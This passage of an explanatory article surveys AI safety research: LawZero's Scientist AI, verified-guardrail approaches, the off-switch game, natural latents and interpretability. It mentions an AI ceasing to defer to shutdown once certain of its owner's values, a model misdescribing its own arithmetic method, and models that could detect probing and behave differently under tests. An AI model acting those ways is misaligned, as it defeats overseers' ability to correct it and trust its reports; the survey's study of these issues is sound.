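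LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions. It does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor. The last exclusion matters because Bengio planned to build such an agent after the guardrail, as he told podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026. The agent would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal safely. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that Scientist AI would have the same kinds of alignment failures as agents.

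So far LawZero has published theory and small experiments. In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, which will help pay for an office in Berlin and computing power in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that the institute plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Training a model to compete with the leading ones would cost billions, and critics fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

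### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, argues that developers of powerful AI should have to meet standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure. It proposes a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions. This model may be a probability distribution over several hypotheses. A specification states which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier checks that a plan keeps their probability low enough. A neural network can propose the plans, and nobody has to understand the network as long as the world model, specification and verifier are sound.

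A neural network can also help with the proof. Suppose an AI controls a power grid, and a second network gives every state of the grid a danger score. The score is never negative, starts at 1, and is at least 1,000 in any blackout. If a verifier confirms that the score never rises on average from one step to the next, the chance of ever reaching a blackout is at most 1 in 1,000, by the same reasoning as for the gambler. Checking such a score is much easier than finding one, which may be very hard.

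The guarantee applies only to the grid as modeled. If the model leaves out ice on the power lines, the proof is still valid, but the power may still fail. For an AI that talks to millions of people, the model would have to predict how they will respond. Building and checking a model that good may be as hard as building and checking the AI.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. ARIA hoped that showing AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025, Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so ARIA would no longer pay to develop specialised ones. It moved the £18 million for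 that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

In May 2026 the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, wrote in her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. Its most encouraging precedent is seL4, a formally verified operating system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

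Software suits this method because the program supplies most of the world model. Yudkowsky also recommended logic for this kind of problem in 2008, and many proofs about software need no probabilities. Ammann still wants the tools to handle uncertain physical systems, with both ordinary probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can quantify. As machines take over the proofs, she expects people to spend more effort checking the specifications and assumptions.

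### Russell's uncertain machines

Russell argues for "well-founded AI", made of parts whose meaning the designers understand, such as logical statements and probabilistic programs. Engineers could then prove properties of the whole system from what they know about its parts. NET-VISA, the nuclear-test detector he helped build, is one such system.

He also has an answer to the problem of defining harm, which is to keep the machine uncertain about what people want. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed a robot that doesn't know how much an action is worth to its owner. Call this value U. The robot can act, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let the owner switch it off. If the owner knows U and forbids the action whenever U is negative, proposing is at least as good as the alternatives:

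E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If U has a 60% chance of being +10 and a 40% chance of being −10, acting is worth 2 on average and proposing is worth 6, so the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

The AI loses its reason to defer once it is certain of U, even if it is wrong. Yudkowsky objected that a capable AI would eventually learn all it could about its owner and then stop deferring. Safety then depends on whether its designers correctly described what it should learn about.

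### When do two minds share a concept?

A guardrail is useful only if it means the same thing by "harm" as people do. *Natural Latents* (2025), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, uses graphs like Pearl's to ask when such a match is certain. Two Bayesian reasoners, say Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

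- Once its value is known, the observations are independent of each other.
- Each observation is enough on its own to determine its value.

For example, two photocopies of the same page might each have their own random smudges but still be readable. The text accounts for everything the copies have in common, and anyone can read it from either copy.

Now suppose Bob explains the copies with some other variable, M, and the copies are also independent given M. The two copies always have the same text, so given M, that text must be independent of itself. This is only possible if M determines the text, so Bob's variable contains Alice's concept.

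Many variables don't qualify. The delivery robot's door fails the second condition, because one reading from a poor sensor doesn't settle whether the door is open. A thousand independent readings from each of two sensors would come very close to meeting it, and Wentworth and Lorell proved that the result still holds with small errors. They note that interesting natural latents are usually approximate, and that sometimes none exists. Nobody has shown that "harm" is a natural latent. The theorem also assumes that the two reasoners already make the same predictions, and it doesn't help anyone find the shared variable among a neural network's weights.

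### Looking inside trained networks

Interpretability researchers instead take networks that companies have already trained and try to work out what those networks compute. *Asking without Telling* (2020) found that language networks of the time had stable internal categories. Some were familiar, such as whether a name belongs to a person, but others did not match the categories linguists normally use.

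In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Activity associated with Texas came first and led to activity associated with Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Because they intervened in the network, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. They also found that the model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, but when asked how it did so, it described the school method of carrying the one.

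This work has the great advantage of applying to AI systems that people already use. But Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take hours. Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero have since disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion weights while the models processed a particular sentence, and found that the models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This may complicate the work, because a model that can detect interference might learn to behave differently during such tests.
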